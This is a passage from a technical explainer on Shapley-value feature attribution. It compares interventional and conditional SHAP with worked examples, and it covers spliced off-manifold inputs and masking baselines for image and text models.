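*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) gives this formula and its counterpart for x2, b2·x2 + (r/2)(b1·x2 − b2·x1). The correction terms are equal and opposite, so the total stays the same. If the model ignores x1, b1 is zero, but x1 still gets (r/2)·b2·x1.

The derivation uses the Gaussian assumption only to make the conditional mean linear. The conditional mean is also linear in the binary example, so the formula applies there too. If we rescale both binary features to mean 0 and variance 1, the model f = x1 has weights b1 = 1/2 and b2 = 0, and the explained input becomes (1, 1). With r = 1, the formula gives 1/4 to each feature, as before.

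Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, studied the model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at the input (1, 1, 1), with means of 0 and variances of 1. The interventional attributions are simply (1, 2, 3). Suppose x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.8 and x1 is independent of both. The attribution of x1 stays at 1, and the formula gives the other two:

- x2: 2 + 0.4 × (3 − 2) = 2.4
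- x3: 3 + 0.4 × (2 − 3) = 2.6

The conditional attributions are therefore (1, 2.4, 2.6). If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.8, the attributions become about (1.84, 2.00, 2.16), which are nearly equal even though the largest weight is three times the smallest.

Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) proved in *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* that, for linear models with any number of Gaussian features, each feature's conditional attribution is a weighted sum of every feature's distance from its mean. The weights depend on the model and the full covariance matrix. If the features are independent, only that feature's own term remains.

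The order in which features enter also affects how hard the attributions are to estimate. For a linear model, a feature's interventional contribution is the same in every order, so a single order gives the exact answer. In the example where only x2 and x3 are correlated, the conditional contribution of x2 is 4.4 if it enters before x3 and 0.4 if it enters after. An estimate from a few random orders can therefore be far from the average of 2.4. In simulations, Chen and colleagues found that estimates of the conditional attributions converged more slowly as the correlation increased.

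The SHAP library offers both calculations for linear models through a LinearExplainer setting with the options "interventional" and "correlation_dependent". The second option shares credit among correlated features.

### Why credit moves

A correlated feature can affect the expected output in two ways. Its value is an input to the model, and it also changes the values we expect the absent features to have. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) calls these the direct and indirect effects. Interventional attributions contain only direct effects, because the absent features keep the same distribution whatever values the present features take.

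One of their examples is a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature and ignores the season. They compare two days at 13 degrees Celsius, one in autumn and one in winter. Suppose the model predicts 100 rentals per degree, and the average temperature is 12 degrees over the year, 14 in autumn and 4 in winter. The model predicts 1,300 rentals for both days, compared with an average of 1,200, so there are 100 extra rentals to explain.

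| Day | Value function | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Interventional | 0 | +100 |
| Winter | Interventional | 0 | +100 |
| Autumn | Conditional | +100 | 0 |
| Winter | Conditional | −400 | +500 |

For the winter day, learning the season first lowers the expected number of rentals from 1,200 to 400, because winter days are usually cold. Learning the temperature then raises it to 1,300, an increase of 900. If the temperature comes first, it raises the expectation from 1,200 to 1,300, and the season then changes nothing because the temperature already determines the output. Averaging the two orders gives −400 for the season and +500 for the temperature. The season's −400 is entirely an indirect effect. In autumn, 13 degrees is slightly colder than usual, so the temperature lowers the expectation by 100 if it enters second and raises it by 100 if it enters first, which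 averages to zero.

In the linear formula, x1 gains r·b2·x1 when it enters first, because its value lets us predict part of x2. When it enters second, it loses r·b1·x2, because we have already predicted part of x1 from x2. Each case occurs in half of the orders, which gives the factor of r/2.

The conditional calculation uses only the joint distribution of the features, so the word "indirect" does not mean that one feature causes the other. As Heskes and colleagues point out, the calculation gives the same attributions whether x1 causes x2, x2 causes x1 or something else causes both.

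Chen and colleagues describe correlation as splitting the credit between features. This fits their example, where 2 and 3 become 2.4 and 2.6, but other weights and inputs behave differently. These are results for two features with a correlation of 0.8:

| Weights b1, b2 | Explained input | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | (1, 1) | 2, 3 | 2.4, 2.6 |
| 2, 2 | (1, 1) | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
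| 0, 3 | (1, 1) | 0, 3 | 1.2, 1.8 |
| 1, −3 | (1, 1) | 1, −3 | −0.6, −1.4 |
| 2, 3 | (1, −1) | 2, −3 | 4, −5 |

When the two features have equal weights and equal values, the interventional and conditional Shapley values are the same, however strong the correlation. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the rule for linear models, weight times distance from the mean, holds for conditional attributions only if the features are independent. That is correct for a rule that has to cover every input, but the two calculations can still agree on a particular input, as the second row shows.

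In the fourth row, x1 has a positive weight and an above-average value, yet its conditional attribution is negative. When x1 is high, x2 tends to be high too, and a high x2 lowers the output by more than a high x1 raises it.

The last row is an unusual input, because features with a strong positive correlation rarely have opposite values. Given x1 = 1, we expect x2 = 0.8, but its actual value is −1. The correction is therefore larger than if we had started from 0, and the two attributions differ more.

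### The attributions depend on which features are listed

In the binary example, the model never uses x2, so an analyst might reasonably leave it out of the explanation. The conditional attribution of x1 is then the full 1/2, but it falls to 1/4 if the analyst includes x2. The interventional attribution of x1 is 1/2 either way.

Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature that isn't an input to the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on data from 25,535 participants in a US health survey to predict death within five years. The inputs were age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was in the survey but not in the model. It received no interventional credit, but when they included it in the conditional calculation, it received some, and the other features became relatively less important. They suggested that this could help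 detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive feature its developers had excluded, although they noted that simpler correlation checks can also do this.

Listing an exact duplicate of a feature can change how credit is divided between the other features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar and colleagues, works out the general case. For example, let A and B be independent features that are equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let the model output their product. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1. Knowing only A or only B leaves the expected output at 0, because the other feature is as likely to be −1 as 1. The expected output rises to 1 only when both features are known, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2.

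Now suppose that the dataset records B twice, and call the second copy C. Knowing either copy is as good as knowing both. There are six orders in which the three features can enter, and the output rises from 0 to 1 as soon as A and at least one copy of B are present:

| Order | Feature that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
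| C, B, A | A |

A gets 2/3 and each copy of B gets 1/6. Together the two copies get 1/3, although B got 1/2 on its own. The model's predictions and the information in the data haven't changed.

Kumar and colleagues applied this to checks for discrimination. If B is a sensitive feature and C is a supposedly harmless one that matches it perfectly, two auditors can report different Shapley values for B in the same model. In the example above, an auditor who lists only A and B reports 1/2, and one who also lists C reports 1/6.

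With only A and B on the list, A's attribution gives equal weight to what A adds on its own and what it adds once B is known. Including the duplicate changes these weights to 1/3 and 2/3. A's attribution therefore rises if A adds more once B is known than on its own, as in the product example. *What makes you unique?* (2021) derives the same weights for a different Shapley measure, of how much each variable distinguishes a person from others in a dataset. Its example of near-duplicate variables is a person's email address and mobile phone number.

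If A adds less once B is known, duplicating B has the opposite effect and lowers A's share. Suppose that knowing either A or B is enough to raise the expected output from 0 to 1. Whichever enters first gets the credit, so each gets 1/2. If a copy of B is added, each of the three features enters first in a third of the orders, so A's share falls to 1/3 and the two copies of B together get 2/3. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves a more general result for games with diminishing returns, in which a player adds less as more of the others are present. If a copy adds nothing once the original is present, each extra copy increases the player's total share, and the first copy increases it most. If A adds the same amount whether or not B is known, A's share stays the same and the copies divide B's share equally.

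Interventional attributions don't change when someone lists an unused column, but they do depend on how the network combines duplicate columns that it uses. In the product example, A, B and C are all 1 for the explained input, and B and C are equal in every row of the data. The four models below have the same output on every row:

| Model | Interventional A, B, C | Conditional A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
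| A·B | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| A × the average of B and C | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| A × the larger of B and C | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| A × the smaller of B and C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

The interventional calculation distinguishes these models by running them on inputs where B and C differ, such as (1, 1, −1), which never occur in the data. Two networks trained on these data could fit every row perfectly but give different outputs for such inputs, so their interventional attributions could differ.

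## What happens when the network is run on inputs that could not occur?

Interventional SHAP combines values from the explained input with values from a background row, which can produce an input that could never occur. If the explained input describes a pregnant woman and the background row describes a man, a coalition that contains pregnancy but not sex gives a pregnant man. The network still returns a number for such an input, and SHAP averages that number into the attributions. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) uses the example of pregnant men to criticise an older importance measure that mixes rows in a similar way.

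Only the empty and the full coalition leave a real input intact, so nearly all of KernelSHAP's network runs use splices.

### Rules that splicing breaks

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar and colleagues, gives the example of a dataset with an engineered feature. The features x1 and x2 follow standard normal distributions, and x3 is always their product. Suppose the explained input is (1, 2, 2) and the background row is (−1, 1, −1):

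| Coalition S | Input to the network | x1·x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | (−1, 1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| {1} | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | −1 |
| {2} | (−1, 2, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| {3} | (−1, 1, 2) | −1 | 2 |
| {1, 2} | (1, 2, −1) | 2 | −1 |
| {1, 3} | (1, 1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| {2, 3} | (−1, 2, 2) | −2 | 2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | (1, 2, 2) | 2 | 2 |

With this background row, the inputs for all six mixed coalitions break the rule that x3 = x1·x2. The training data contain no such inputs, so the network was never trained to give sensible outputs for them. Six of the eight coalition values are therefore outputs of this kind.

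Network traffic data, which security systems use to detect intrusions, have many rules of this kind. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) lists several. The longest packet can't be shorter than the average packet, the range column must equal the maximum minus the minimum, and flags that exist only in TCP must be zero for other protocols. A splice can break the first rule by taking the maximum from one connection and the average from another.

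A single baseline also produces inputs that could not occur, because each coalition mixes it with the explained input. Some methods draw each absent feature separately instead of taking them all from one row. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that this makes the problem worse, because it also breaks the relations among the absent features. Masking images and deleting words cause a similar problem.

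*Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem geometrically. Suppose that d hidden variables determine all n features, apart from a little noise. Real inputs then satisfy n − d equations, so they lie on a d-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, inside the n-dimensional input space. The example above has three features and one equation, so its manifold is a curved sheet. Splicing usually moves the input off the manifold.

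### Same predictions, different attributions

Training fits a network to the data and puts no direct constraint on its outputs elsewhere. A small example shows how much freedom this leaves. Take the two binary features from the previous section, which are always equal, and this family of models:

f = (1 − k)·x1 + k·x2

On real data x1 = x2, so f equals their common value whatever k is. k affects only f(1, 0), which is 1 − k, and f(0, 1), which is k. Neither input ever occurs, so testing f on real data cannot distinguish between values of k.

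The interventional attributions do depend on k. The model is linear and each feature of the input (1, 1) is 1/2 above its mean, so x1 gets 1/2 − k/2 and x2 gets k/2:

| k | f(1, 0) | f(0, 1) | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 | −1, 3/2 | 1/4, 1/4 |
| 101 | −100 | 101 | −50, 50.5 | 1/4, 1/4 |

With k = 3, x1 has a negative attribution, although in the data a high x1 always goes with a high output. With k = 101, both attributions are much larger in magnitude than the prediction of 1. The two attributions add up to 1/2 in every row, so efficiency always holds and checking it does not reveal the problem.

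The training procedure, rather than the data, determines k. Suppose we train this linear model by gradient descent. Because x1 and x2 are equal in every row, their weights receive identical updates, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value. If x1's weight starts 0.2 above x2's, the weights end at 0.6 and 0.4 and the attributions are 0.3 and 0.2. If it starts 0.2 below, the attributions swap. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which pushes k towards 1/2. That makes values like 101 unlikely in this model, but the attributions then reflect the penalty.

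If a network outputs a probability, every coalition value lies between 0 and 1, so every attribution lies between −1 and 1. Many users instead explain the log-odds, the score before the network converts it into a probability, and attributions on that scale have no such limit.

*Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) covers the general case. If two models have similar outputs on both real and spliced inputs, their interventional attributions are also similar. If the outputs are similar only on real inputs, the difference between the attributions may be unbounded. El-Mahmoud and colleagues proved that an explanation method that queries models only on inputs satisfying the rules gives two models the same explanation if they agree on those inputs.

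Methods that avoid running spliced inputs can still depend on what the network would output for them. DeepSHAP, for instance, runs the network only on real inputs, but for the model above it gives exactly 1/2 − k/2 and k/2. It uses the network's weights, which also determine the outputs on impossible inputs.

The conditional attributions are the same for every k only because x1 and x2 never differ. If x1 and x2 differ in one row in a thousand, the conditional attributions at (1, 1) are 0.2475 and 0.2525 for k = 3, but about 0.15 and 0.35 for k = 101. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) argues more generally that a model's behaviour where data are sparse can distort conditional attributions as well as interventional ones. In this example, the interventional attributions change far more with k.

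### How trained models extrapolate

Trained networks may behave better than the worst case in the example. Hooker and Mentch studied this with permutation importance, which shuffles one column of the data and measures how much the model's error rises. Each shuffled row is a splice in which one feature comes from a different row. SHAP uses these splices too, along with others that replace many features at once.

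Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 rows with ten features and a target that was a weighted sum of the features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and x9 had a weight of 1.2. They fitted linear models, random forests and neural networks with one hidden layer of 20 units, and repeated the simulation 50 times. When all features were independent, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, the linear models still ranked the features correctly, but the forests and networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, and often above x9. Larger training sets removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

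A simpler simulation suggested why. The target depended only on x1, but x2 was strongly correlated with x1, so almost no rows had a high x1 and a low x2 or the reverse. When a hundred neural networks were trained on such data, their predictions varied more from network to network as the inputs moved away from the data, and this variation made irrelevant changes in x2 look important. The random forests had a systematic bias instead. Where data were sparse, they averaged training rows from the nearest populated regions, so their outputs varied with x2 even though the target didn't.

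Networks don't always produce this result. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation with different software. For both the networks and the linear models, the importance of x1 and x2 stayed close to what it was when the features were independent. Only the forests inflated it. A network can extrapolate well, especially when the true relationship is as simple as a weighted sum, but we can't tell from its accuracy on real data whether it does.

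Borgonovo and colleagues also computed SHAP values for models of Boston house prices, using a dataset with 506 entries and 13 features. Their most accurate model was a linear regression with a term for every pair of features. For one house, the model predicted a price of 6.0, in thousands of dollars, and the property tax rate had an attribution of 448. The average price was about 22.5, so if the average prediction was similar, the other twelve attributions added up to about −465. The model outputs used to compute this explanation included a price of −1,000.

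This regression had the lowest error of the three models on held-out houses, so it would have looked best in an ordinary test. Its interaction terms multiply features together, and the products can become very large when a splice combines values that don't normally go together. Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation had little effect overall on a small neural network and a random forest trained on the same data. But the network's permutation importance for access to main roads was about four times as high with free shuffling as with one of their methods that keeps shuffled values plausible. Some of that difference would occur even without extrapolation error, because plausible replacements are closer to the original values and so change the output less.

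### How often the inputs are invalid

Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, counted how often SHAP's coalitions break rules in the data. They looked for functional dependencies, which are rules that one or two columns determine another. For example, a person's age determines whether a table lists them as young, middle-aged or older. These are the shares of KernelSHAP's coalitions that broke at least one such rule:

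| Dataset | Features | Rules found | Coalitions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPC-H | 22 | 426 | 98.7% |
| Churn | 20 | 29 | 96.1% |
| Churn Modelling | 11 | 45 | 90.2% |
| SpeedDating | 121 | 58 | 88.5% |
| MovieLens 20M | 5 | 3 | 87.7% |
| Synthetic loans | 11 | 19 | 80.5% |
| Amazon Employee Access | 9 | 4 | 56.0% |
| German Credit | 20 | 6 | 18.9% |
| UW-CSE | 7 | 6 | 5.8% |

Two other ways of sampling coalitions gave broadly similar results.

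A few rules can make a high percentage of the inputs impossible. A rule that links two features can break only if a coalition contains exactly one of them. If each feature is equally likely to be present or absent, that happens in half of all coalitions. With five such rules on separate pairs of features, 97 per cent of coalitions split at least one pair. A split pair may still satisfy its rule if the background row happens to have a compatible value.

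A coalition that breaks one rule counts the same in these percentages as a coalition that breaks fifty. In TPC-H, a benchmark database of business orders, almost every coalition broke at least one rule, but the average coalition broke only about 16 per cent of the rules.

Some of the rules may also be accidents of the sample. If no two loans in a table of 1,000 have the same amount and the same duration, those two columns together "determine" every other column, and a possible splice will count as a violation. All six rules in German Credit, which has 1,000 rows, involve a pair of columns in this way. But the count leaves out relations that hold only approximately. An adult who is 1.9 metres tall and weighs 40 kilograms breaks no exact rule, but a network trained on ordinary adults would still have to extrapolate. The figures could therefore be too high for some datasets and too low for others.

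Intrusion detection has no comparable figure yet. El-Mahmoud and colleagues defined the probability that an explanation uses at least one rule-breaking input, but left measuring it to later work.

Invalid inputs can distort an explanation, and the amount of distortion depends on both how many there are and what the model outputs for them. Lee and colleagues showed this with an artificial loan approval model that used only age for valid inputs. For impossible combinations of age and life stage, the model added an extra amount that depended on life stage. KernelSHAP's coalitions produced impossible combinations 31.8 per cent of the time, however large the extra amount was. As the researchers increased it, life stage overtook age as the top feature in more and more explanations, even though the predictions for real applicants stayed the same.

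### Two experiments on wrong explanations

In most applications nobody knows the correct explanation, so it is hard to tell when an attribution is wrong. Frye and colleagues therefore made a dataset of 10,000 points, each with 20 features, in which they knew what made each outlier unusual. In 99 per cent of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the remaining 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value, so an outlier might have its first five features near 1 and the other fifteen near 0.

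Frye and colleagues trained an isolation forest to detect the outliers, using a set of decision trees that scores a point by how easily random splits separate it from the rest. The forest classified every point correctly at every noise level. The researchers explained its scores for the outliers and counted an explanation as correct only if the first five features had the five largest attributions. With interventional attributions, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds were wrong when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15. Conditional attributions, which the researchers could calculate directly because they knew the distribution that had generated the data, had a much lower error rate.

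Splicing caused the errors. Suppose a coalition contains a few of the outlier's last fifteen features, all near 0, and the background row has a hidden value of 1. The splice has some features near 0 and the rest near 1, so it looks like an outlier itself. The score therefore rises before any of the first five features joins the coalition, and normal features get part of the credit.

The experiment is good evidence that interventional attributions can misidentify what makes a real case unusual. It is weaker evidence about neural networks, because an isolation forest is a different kind of model whose task is to detect broken relations between features, and splicing produces those broken relations. The experiment also evaluates explanations against how the outliers arose. The forest gives high scores to many of the spliced inputs, so an attribution to a normal feature may describe the forest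 accurately but explain the outlier incorrectly.

The second experiment did use a neural network, which Frye and colleagues trained to predict whether an abalone, a kind of shellfish, was older or younger than the median age. The network took eight physical characteristics as inputs and was right 78 per cent of the time. For each abalone, they explained the probability the network gave to the correct answer, then averaged each feature's attributions over the data. These averages add up to the network's accuracy, measured by those probabilities, minus a reference level, so each average looks like the feature's share of the accuracy.

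With the interventional value function, one feature had a large negative average, as if the network would predict better without it. With the conditional value function, all the averages were positive. The inputs include four weights and three lengths, which are closely related, so most spliced inputs describe an animal whose measurements are inconsistent with each other.

Frye and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small artificial dataset that can be thought of as medical. Patients with severe disease get more intensive treatment and are more likely to die, but at any given severity, treatment lowers the risk slightly. In real data, intensive treatment helps to predict death because it suggests severe disease. Splicing creates too many patients with mild disease and intensive treatment, or the reverse. In those cases treatment predicts the outcome poorly, and its average attribution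 becomes negative.

A negative average is a mistake only if we read it as a share of accuracy on real data. It may correctly describe the network's outputs across all the splices, but few people would read a chart of feature importance that way. The difference can also matter for fairness, because a model's off-manifold behaviour can make its attributions misleading about how much its real predictions depend on a sensitive feature such as sex.

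### When behaviour on impossible inputs matters

Supporters of interventional attributions can reply that a network is a function, and its outputs on unusual inputs are part of what it computes. The models with k = 0 and k = 3 are different functions, because the first ignores x2 and the second gives it a weight of 3. The interventional attributions reflect this difference, but the conditional attributions are 1/4 and 1/4 for both models.

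The reply works best when the "impossible" inputs could occur. Suppose x1 and x2 are readings from two sensors that measure the same thing, and they are always equal in the training data because both sensors were working. If the second sensor fails and reads 0 when the true value is 1, the model with k = 0 still outputs 1, but the model with k = 3 outputs −2. An engineer would want to know this before relying on the model. The same applies to data-entry errors, deliberate tampering and use on a new population in which the features are related differently.

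If an input really is impossible, the network's output for it shouldn't affect the explanation of a real case. For example, if software calculates x3 from x1 and x2 every time the network runs, the network will never receive an x3 that doesn't match them, so its output for such an input can't affect any applicant or patient.

Even for the engineer, an attribution is an indirect way to learn about unusual inputs. Frye and colleagues object that running a network on random splices is not a controlled study of how it uses its features. The engineer can't tell from an attribution of −1 for x1 that the output is −2 when the second sensor fails. In a larger network, errors on different splices can also cancel in the average. If a particular failure matters, it is better to run the network on that failure.

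Two checks can show whether extrapolation is a problem for a SHAP explanation. One is to compare the network's outputs on the splices with its outputs on real data, which is how Borgonovo and colleagues found the house price of −1,000. Outputs far outside the normal range are a clear warning, but outputs within it can still be wrong. The other is to retrain the network from different random starting weights and explain the same prediction with the same background rows. If several networks make nearly the same predictions on real data but a feature's attributions differ greatly between them, the data didn't determine that feature's attribution.

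## What should stand in for a missing pixel or word?

In a table of medical data, we can replace a patient's blood pressure with the average, which is at least a value that somebody might have. Images and text have no such neutral value. Every pixel value is a colour, so blacking out part of a photograph adds a black square to the picture. Deleting a word leaves a different sentence and can reverse the meaning, as when "not good" becomes "good".

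Hiding a single pixel also removes almost no information, because it is usually easy to guess from its neighbours. One solution is to treat larger areas as features, for example by dividing a picture of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total) into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Hiding a patch can remove an eye or a wheel, but the replacement is also large enough to affect the prediction.

### Why a black baseline ignores black pixels

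A feature whose value equals its baseline value gets an attribution of zero, because adding it to any coalition S leaves the input unchanged, so v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is 0. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore gets zero attribution, even if it is part of the object that the network recognises.

Consider an image with only two regions, a centre with brightness c and a surround with brightness s, where 0 is black and 1 is white. The model f = s(1 − c) detects dark shapes on a light background. Its output is 1 for a black centre on a white surround.

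| Baseline image | Reference prediction | Attribution of centre | Attribution of surround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The model responds to the contrast between the two regions, but the attribution goes entirely to the surround with a black baseline and entirely to the centre with a white one.

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, studied this problem using integrated gradients, a method related to SHAP. Integrated gradients changes the baseline image gradually into the explained one and tracks the gradient for each pixel, which is the rate at which the output changes with that pixel:

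attribution of i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average gradient for i along the way

These attributions also add up to the prediction minus the baseline's prediction. The first factor is zero for any pixel that matches the baseline, so when Sturmfels and colleagues explained a photograph of a killer whale using a black baseline, the black parts of the whale got no credit. They pointed out that the same thing can happen in medicine, where a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal but would get an attribution of zero if the baseline were all zeros.

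### Blur, noise and other images

A baseline of any single colour gives no attribution to pixels of that colour, so Sturmfels and colleagues examined several alternatives. One gives each pixel the colour farthest from its own. Every pixel then differs from the baseline, but the baseline resembles a negative of the photograph and still contains a lot of information about it.

A blurred copy of the image keeps the broad shapes but loses fine detail. Blurring hardly changes a pixel that resembles its neighbours, so smooth areas tend to get little credit and edges get more. Random noise doesn't favour edges, but some noisy pixels will match the explained image by chance and tend to get little credit as a result. Averaging the attributions over many noise images reduces this problem.

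A background of real training images doesn't systematically ignore any colour, but it needs more samples to give a stable result. With KernelSHAP, it also produces collages, such as a dog with patches from a photo of a kitchen.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines on Inception V4, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They took 1,000 photographs that the network classified correctly, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with either average or blurred values, and measured how quickly the score for the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also used blurring, which suggests that explanations score better when they use the same replacement as the test.

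In a second test, Sturmfels and colleagues covered a box around the centre of each heatmap. All the baselines performed about the same, and only slightly better than a random map, possibly because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. They did not name a best baseline.

### How masking changes an image network's predictions

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) call errors caused by the replacement itself "missingness bias". They compared two networks of similar size on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. One was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. It slides small filters across the picture and therefore needs a value in every position, so they blacked out patches for this network.

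The other was ViT-S, a vision transformer. It cuts the picture into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues could drop the tokens for absent patches and run the network on the rest.

Blacking out half the patches at random shifted ResNet's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. ResNet's predictions were already largely unrelated to the picture's content when a quarter of it was black. They also changed quickly when the researchers removed the least important-looking patches first, so losing relevant content can't be the whole explanation. The transformer usually kept its original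 prediction or switched to a related class, such as sea slug for the flatworm.

Filling in missing pixels with the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave results similar to black. Blurring reduced the bias but left some of the content visible. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what a completely blurred picture showed.

Some of the transformer's advantage came from its design rather than from dropping tokens. Even with black patches, it was much less biased than ResNet, though dropping tokens worked better. Training the transformer only on complete pictures seems to have mattered little here. After Jain and colleagues retrained it with half the patches missing, removing patches changed its predictions about as often as before, whereas retraining ResNet with black patches made a large difference.

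#### From wrong predictions to wrong explanations

Jain and colleagues tested how the bias affects explanations with LIME, which switches patches on and off as KernelSHAP does but weights the results differently. They explained each photograph using eight baseline colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to its minimum or maximum. For ResNet, the most important patches under two different colours overlapped almost as little as randomly chosen patches. The transformer's explanations were identical across colours because dropping tokens doesn't involve a colour, though this consistency doesn't prove that the explanations are correct.

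They then removed the top-ranked patches to see how quickly the predictions changed. ResNet's predictions changed at about the same rate whether the ranking came from its own explanation, another network's or a random list. The masks did so much damage that the test could not separate a good explanation from a random one. The transformer's predictions changed fastest when the ranking came from its own explanation, as they should.

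Shapley values depend heavily on images with many patches missing, because the formula makes a patch equally likely to enter at any position in the order. With 196 patches, in three-quarters of the orders, at least a quarter of the picture is still masked after the patch enters. Masking a quarter of the picture was enough to make ResNet's predictions largely unrelated to the photograph. The experiments used LIME, but SHAP with black patches would run the network on the same kind of image.

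Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant patches, its prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A SHAP heatmap of this scan could mark healthy tissue as evidence of a tumour, because blacking out that tissue lowers the tumour score.

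Sridhar and colleagues measured the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on masked and on complete inputs. This measure is less useful when most of the input is missing. If everything is masked, any deterministic model will give the same answer every time, so the measured bias will be large even if the model sensibly guesses the most common class.

A simple linear adjustment to the model's outputs reduced the bias. It was fitted so that the adjusted prediction for a masked input would match the original prediction for the complete one. On the brain scans, the patches that SHAP and LIME ranked highest after the adjustment better preserved the model's confidence when shown alone. But the adjustment is fitted to match the original prediction even when the mask covers the tumour, and the new explanation describes the network and the adjustment together.

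### Replacing words

Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, uses the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a classifier based on the language model BERT rated as negative. If "confusing" is absent, there are several ways to fill the gap:

| Replacement | Resulting text | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | plot is fun but | The sentence breaks off |
| Mask or padding marker | plot is fun but, then the marker | The classifier may not treat the marker as an unknown word |
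| Word from another review | plot is fun but an | The text may make no sense |
| Word sampled to fit the others | plot is fun but vague | The new word may mean nearly the same |

BERT learned by guessing hidden words, so its original training included mask markers. But developers usually turn it into a classifier by training it further on complete sentences, so the classifier's output for a masked sentence may still be unreliable.

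Lu compared the last two options in the table, which correspond to the interventional and conditional value functions. The film review shows how a fluent replacement can mislead. The classifier gave a negative rating a probability of 0.03 for "plot is fun but brief" and 0.51 for "practice is fun but brief". By this comparison, "plot" lowers the probability of a negative rating by 0.48, but Lu's reference ranking lists it as the second strongest word in favour of that rating. The difference between the two probabilities depends as much on the effect of "practice" as on the effect of "plot".

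Lu then explained BERT's predictions on five datasets, using 1,000 samples to estimate the Shapley values. On two sets of reviews and a task about whether one sentence follows from another, replacing missing words with words from other texts gave better explanations than using words sampled to fit the surrounding text. The fitted words gave better explanations when the model that supplied them had trained on text from the same dataset. To score the explanations, Lu replaced the top-ranked words with padding and measured the effect on the prediction. The scores therefore depend on using padding as the replacement, though deleting the words gave similar results.

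Lu also proposed giving less weight to replacement words that strongly suggest a particular label. This weighting improved the scores for both kinds of replacement, and weighted words from other texts scored best. However, the method multiplies the output without the word by a number between 0 and 1 and leaves the output with the word unchanged, so the attributions no longer have to add up to the difference between the two predictions.

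#### Larger language models

Sridhar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a larger language model, on two sets of medical exam questions. They replaced words with the invented string "UNKWORDS" and compared this with dropping the tokens and blocking the model's attention to them. Across their image, text and table tasks, changing the replacement had inconsistent effects on the bias, which is 0 when the predicted classes don't shift. Fine-tuning Llama on questions with about half the tokens replaced still left a bias of 0.17 on one set and 0.15 on the other. The same kind of fine-tuning brought the bias below 0.001 for the brain scans.

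Deletion is more natural when the features are separate items in a list. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini a list of a patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. Removing a symptom leaves an ordinary prompt, but the model may respond as if the patient doesn't have that symptom, when it is meant to be unknown.

The model's answer is a piece of text, so Naudot and colleagues turned it into a number by measuring its similarity to the answer for the full list of symptoms. A high attribution means that including a symptom brings the answer closer to the one for the full list. It doesn't measure how much the symptom raises the probability of the disease.

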